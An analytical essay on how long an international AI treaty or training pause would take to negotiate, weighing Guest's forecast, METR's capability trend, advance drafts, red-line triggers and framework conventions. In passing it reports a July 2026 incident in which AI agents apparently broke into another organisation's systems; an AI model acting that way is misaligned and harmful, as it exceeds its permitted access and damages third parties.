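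In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the downsides. They favour policies that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks proved unlikely. The ozone controls would have passed that test because they cost the United States little. A ten-year halt to training passes only if one already thinks the danger is substantial. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. That is possible, but it would not lower the cost of a pause.

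## How long an AI treaty would take, and what can be prepared before a crisis

Even if political will changed overnight, governments would still have to negotiate a treaty. Oliver Guest, who introduced the term "risk awareness moment", tried in 2023 to estimate how long that would take after such a moment.

### Guest's forecast

Guest had in mind an agreement between the United States and China that would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend. Officials would judge a run's risk partly by its size and check compliance through inspections and monitoring devices on chips. Members would keep AI chips from countries outside the agreement.

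He put the chance that the two countries would negotiate seriously for this at about 40 percent, on two conditions. Policymakers and the public in both countries would already have had their risk awareness moments, and advocates would have to push hard, with at least ten people working mainly on this agreement. The figure comes from multiplying two guesses. Guest gave a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would agree informally on what they wanted, and then a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China would follow:

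0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

He counted talks as serious only if they would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first, so the other 60 percent includes cases where talks break down. He found no data on how often proposed agreements succeed, so both guesses rest on his judgement.

If serious talks happened, Guest expected about four years between the risk awareness moment and signature, with a 90 percent interval of two to eight years. He started from the average times for five groups of past agreements, weighted by how relevant he thought each group was.

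| Past agreements | Weight | Mean time in years | Weight × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
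| **Weighted average** | | | **4.54** |

The safeguards agreements account for about two-fifths of the total. In these, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. Guest counted from the day a country joined that treaty until its safeguards agreement took effect, whereas the other groups end at signature. If you leave this group out and rescale the remaining weights, the average falls by more than a year:

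(0.34 + 0.78 + 0.58 + 0.96) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 3.3 years

Both averages probably understate how long treaties take, because all five groups include only agreements that governments reached. The averages also mostly leave out the time before formal talks, as Guest acknowledges. That stage took 22 months for the pandemic agreement.

Guest then adjusted for differences between AI and the past cases. He thought frightened governments would hurry, though they might also wait to learn which measures work. Limits on AI would be somewhat harder to verify than limits on many weapons, and international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. Together, these adjustments took only half a year off his starting figure.

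The fastest agreements after a crisis took less time than this, but they required less of states than Guest's treaty would. The reactor safety convention took eight years, the top of Guest's range. START I, which Finke calls perhaps the closest existing agreement to a limit on frontier AI, took nine. Four years therefore seems possible for a deep treaty, but somewhat optimistic.

### Whether four years would be soon enough

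Later in 2023, a follow-up forecast put the chance that governments could conclude Guest's agreement before it stopped being useful at 40 percent or more. The forecast's author made an overall judgement and didn't calculate the figure from the individual assumptions. By early December 2026, some of those assumptions could be checked against what had happened.

| Assumption in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
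|---|---|
| 60% chance of a risk awareness moment among policymakers by 2026 | Many expected triggers have occurred, but the White House still opposes international limits |
| About four years from that moment to signature | Untested |
| Another 6 to 12 months before oversight works fully | Untested |
| 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 | It did not arrive |
| 50% chance of transformative AI by 2045 | Open |

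Transformative AI here means software that could raise world economic growth from 2 or 3 percent a year to more than 20 percent. The dates come from a review of other people's forecasts.

The follow-up listed events that might cause a risk awareness moment, including serious incidents, large jumps in capability and influential people calling for a moratorium. Versions of all three had happened by late 2026. Yet Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that later that month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. Some American policymakers are clearly alarmed, but the president, whose government would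 have to negotiate a treaty, is not alarmed enough to want one.

A 60 percent forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. The triggers were easier to predict than their effect on the people in power.

Suppose the risk awareness moment came at the start of 2027. On Guest's central estimate, governments would sign a treaty in early 2031, and oversight would work fully by about the end of that year. The follow-up suggested that a treaty might lose its value around two years before transformative AI arrived, because economies would already depend too heavily on AI to restrict it. The treaty would then be in time only if transformative AI arrived after about 2034, though this cutoff varies from 2032 to 2038 across Guest's range. On these assumptions, a treaty negotiated at the usual speed would be too late if transformative AI arrived by 2030, but well in time if it arrived in 2045.

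### What a delay means at the current pace

METR (2026) tracks AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It estimates that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or a little over every four months. With a doubling time of exactly four months, a delay multiplies the task length by

2^(months of delay ÷ 4)

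The table applies this to a model that can handle one-hour tasks when the clock starts, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Delay | Doublings | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (Chernobyl conventions) | 1.25 | 2.4 hours |
| 2 years (Guest's lower bound) | 6 | 64 hours |
| 28 months (Montreal Protocol) | 7 | 128 hours |
| 4 years (Guest's central estimate) | 12 | About 2 working years |
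| 8 years (Guest's upper bound) | 24 | About 8,400 working years |

These figures extrapolate a trend and are not a forecast, as the absurd last row shows. They are also sensitive to small changes in the doubling time. Over four years, a doubling time of four months multiplies the task length by about 4,100, while 131 days gives about 2,300. METR's previous estimate for the same period, 165 days, gives about 460. Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete also does not make it twice as dangerous.

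Even the slowest of these rates would make negotiation difficult, because the AI systems under discussion would change greatly before the talks ended, whereas the ozone delegates dealt with the same CFCs throughout. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, points to the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation. When AI became politically prominent, more senior politicians took over, reopened compromises their officials had reached, and nearly let the law fail. He expects the same to happen to any treaty that takes years to negotiate.

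Governments could reduce the problem by freezing the largest training runs while they negotiated. The nuclear powers suspended their tests during the test ban talks, but the Soviet Union resumed testing two years before the treaty was signed. An AI freeze would also have to begin before governments had agreed how to verify it.

### Drafts written in advance

Much of the preparation is drafting a text in advance. The Chatham House report by Wilkinson and colleagues recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, in which the main duties and wording are settled and the rest is in separate modules that governments can adapt to the crisis. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs to the ozone treaty. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments wanted it.

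The example supports a narrower claim than the report makes. A finished draft can save drafting time, but this one did not obviously make governments willing to agree any sooner. The Kigali negotiators were also amending a treaty that nearly every country had already joined.

The most complete text for an AI treaty is by Scher and colleagues. They offer it as an illustration and expect that separate agreements would cover different parts of it. They also leave some details for later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did the same with its inspections, leaving the details to safeguards agreements that took an average of 9.4 years in Guest's table. Deferring details can therefore allow a treaty to be signed earlier without letting inspectors start work any sooner, and a pause that depends on verification can't properly begin until they can.

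Manheim doubts that drafts like this will determine what a real treaty contains. In his view, governments agree on a goal first and work out the rules by negotiating. He cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear weapons under international control. The Soviet Union shared the stated goal but disagreed with the method, and an agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons took another two decades. Governments then dealt with one part of the problem at a time. His example of the opposite mistake is the pandemic agreement, whose negotiators never agreed on its purpose and ended up with a mixture of everyone's proposals.

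Manheim wants governments to start talks now with one clear aim, that nobody builds superintelligence until it is known to be safe, and to settle the thresholds and inspection rules during the negotiations. This makes sense if the main governments share that aim, but the US and China have not yet shown that they do.

The 1986 nuclear notification treaty is a partial counterexample, since much of its text came from earlier guidelines. But specialists from both superpowers had helped write those guidelines, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues comes from a non-profit. A draft probably saves the most time if the governments that will have to sign it have already argued over it. American and Chinese officials could discuss a text on reporting incidents in this way well before either government wanted a pause.

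### Triggers agreed beforehand

Governments could also agree in advance on what should trigger a response. Chatham House suggests "red lines" that would activate a set procedure, such as sharing reports when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. Within each country, defined conditions would activate emergency powers that let officials demand data from companies, temporarily restrict a system and open international channels, subject to court scrutiny.

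This would spare governments from arguing during a crisis about whether it was serious enough to act on. In July 2026, for example, a trigger that covered any AI agent breaking into another organisation's systems would have applied immediately. Such rules are hard to write, though. The Future Society (2026) reports on closed meetings in Athens where experts discussed how to make red lines measurable and enforceable, and which institutions would be needed to prevent and prepare for serious incidents.

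Someone also has to decide whether a line has been crossed. If governments left that decision to the country where the incident happened, as the nuclear notification convention does, that country could keep quiet. An independent body could decide instead, but it would need access to the evidence, most of which belongs to the AI companies.

A trigger can also be too narrow. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials acted as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download, and the officials lost their leverage over the first developer. A plan to restrict one company's product would then have failed,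 so a useful trigger would have to cover a capability in any model that has it.

### A framework first and protocols later

A framework convention could shorten the wait for a first agreement by leaving the hardest questions to later protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this may be the most workable form for an AI treaty. They worry that the alternative is two rival treaties, one among the United States and its allies and another led by China among poorer countries. Vague shared duties might keep both groups in one forum. A framework would also let governments wait for better evidence before settling the details. A single rushed treaty could lock in poor rules for decades, because treaties are hard to amend.

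However, some governments would treat the vague duties as all they ever had to do. Protocols can also take a very long time, as the gaps listed by Villalobos and Maas show.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between their entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Montreal Protocol | Under 4 months |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
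| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |

These figures include ratification time, so they overstate how long the talks lasted. For example, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol about five and a half years after the climate convention. Even that is long enough for more than 16 doublings at the four-month doubling time.

Ozone was the exception partly because delegates called for a protocol conference when they adopted the framework. Villalobos and Maas propose something similar for AI. Their hybrid convention would set specific duties where states already agree and oblige members to negotiate a list of protocols, perhaps by fixed dates. An institution would be able to check compliance from the start. They also suggest making access to markets or some benefits of AI depend on compliance.

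A deadline makes delay visible, but it can't make governments agree. Members of the World Health Organization set one for the annex to the pandemic agreement and have already extended it. The hybrid would help most with duties that states are nearly ready to accept, such as reporting incidents. It would mainly give states a forum for arguing about a limit on training.

### Emergency roles for existing bodies

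Some preparation doesn't need a treaty. Chatham House suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis role to financial shocks that AI causes. The UN's office for digital technology could write procedures for cross-border incidents. AI safety institutes could form rapid-response teams, starting among allies that already share intelligence.

Wilkinson and colleagues say attempts to build such institutions from nothing after a crisis are likely to fail. That is too strong as a general rule, since governments negotiated the *Titanic* convention without a standing agency for shipping. But agreeing on how many lifeboats ships must carry is far easier than working out how to inspect a data centre, so experienced staff would probably matter more for an AI treaty.

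The US-China incident channel shows how much work can remain after an announcement. In mid-November 2026, nearly two months after the two governments announced it, the channel was not yet operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Senior officials still mostly contacted each other directly.

The two governments may also have little to send through such a channel. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has broad power over its companies but divides oversight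 among several agencies.

A hotline is little use if the government at one end doesn't know about the incident. OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents were probably behind the July attack. Each country could introduce reporting rules and pay for more testing without waiting for the other.

The preparation Guest most wants is for researchers to develop and test ways of monitoring how people use AI chips. Starting this work early may save more time than any other preparation, because politicians can shorten talks by compromising, but they can't make an untested monitoring device reliable that way.

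### Leicht's case against building institutions early

Leicht thinks most work on international institutions for AI is premature. The United States needs little from other countries, because it can regulate its own companies. Verification would expose secrets that both great powers guard closely. Smaller countries have little leverage. Governments disagree about how important AI is, so they disagree about what a treaty would be worth.

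He expects agreements to come in reaction to specific events, such as a cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. His model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which governments signed only once Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. His other example is the 2015 deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country. On this view, leaders will settle the important points themselves in late-night crisis meetings.

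Events have since supported part of this argument. The American government still refuses international limits, as he expected. But he also wrote that smaller powers knew and cared less about AI than the United States and China did. The September 2026 appeal for control of frontier AI came from smaller powers, and neither the United States nor China joined it.

His example of Iran also partly weakens his argument. The deal was reactive, but it relied on inspectors from the IAEA, which governments had founded in the 1950s. A new AI agency might never receive that kind of authority, and years of work on it could then be wasted. Still, a narrow deal reached in a crisis would need someone competent to carry it out.

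Leicht wants short proposals ready "in the drawer", written in the language of whichever policy area the crisis affects and divided into parts that leaders can accept separately. He also wants experts to brief countries that might mediate, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India. Chatham House recommends much the same, but Leicht would put much less effort into permanent institutions.

### When a crisis leads to a bad agreement

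Preparation may also be needed to prevent a bad agreement. Leicht warns that the 1919 Treaty of Versailles came out of the kind of leader-driven diplomacy he expects for AI. Public anger at Germany pushed expert advice aside, and the settlement helped destabilise Europe. A large group of American scholars had studied the likely issues for more than a year before the peace conference, but having good advice ready didn't ensure that leaders would follow it.

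A crisis could also lead governments to accept only the easy duties. Modular drafts might make this more likely, because a minister could adopt the module on incident reports, announce that the government had acted, and set aside the module on training limits. Supporters of a pause would then have to choose between accepting a small agreement that might use up public attention and waiting for a larger one that might never come. Accepting the small agreement first worked well enough after Chernobyl, but it would be a worse choice for AI if capabilities kept growing at anything like their recent rate.

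Alarm might speed up AI development. Guest noted that raising awareness of the risks earlier could encourage a crash programme or attract reckless developers. Governments that see AI as dangerous may also want more of it under their own control. VOA reports that in mid-November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to cooperate against theft and smuggling and to protect private investment. China's foreign ministry objected to such exclusive groups.

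The declaration grew out of a partnership formed in December 2025, and nothing indicates that the July attack prompted it. But it shows that these governments can cooperate on AI when the aim is to secure their own supply. That cooperation could help them enforce a limit on training, since it covers sensitive technology and the parts needed to make it, though it does not currently include China.
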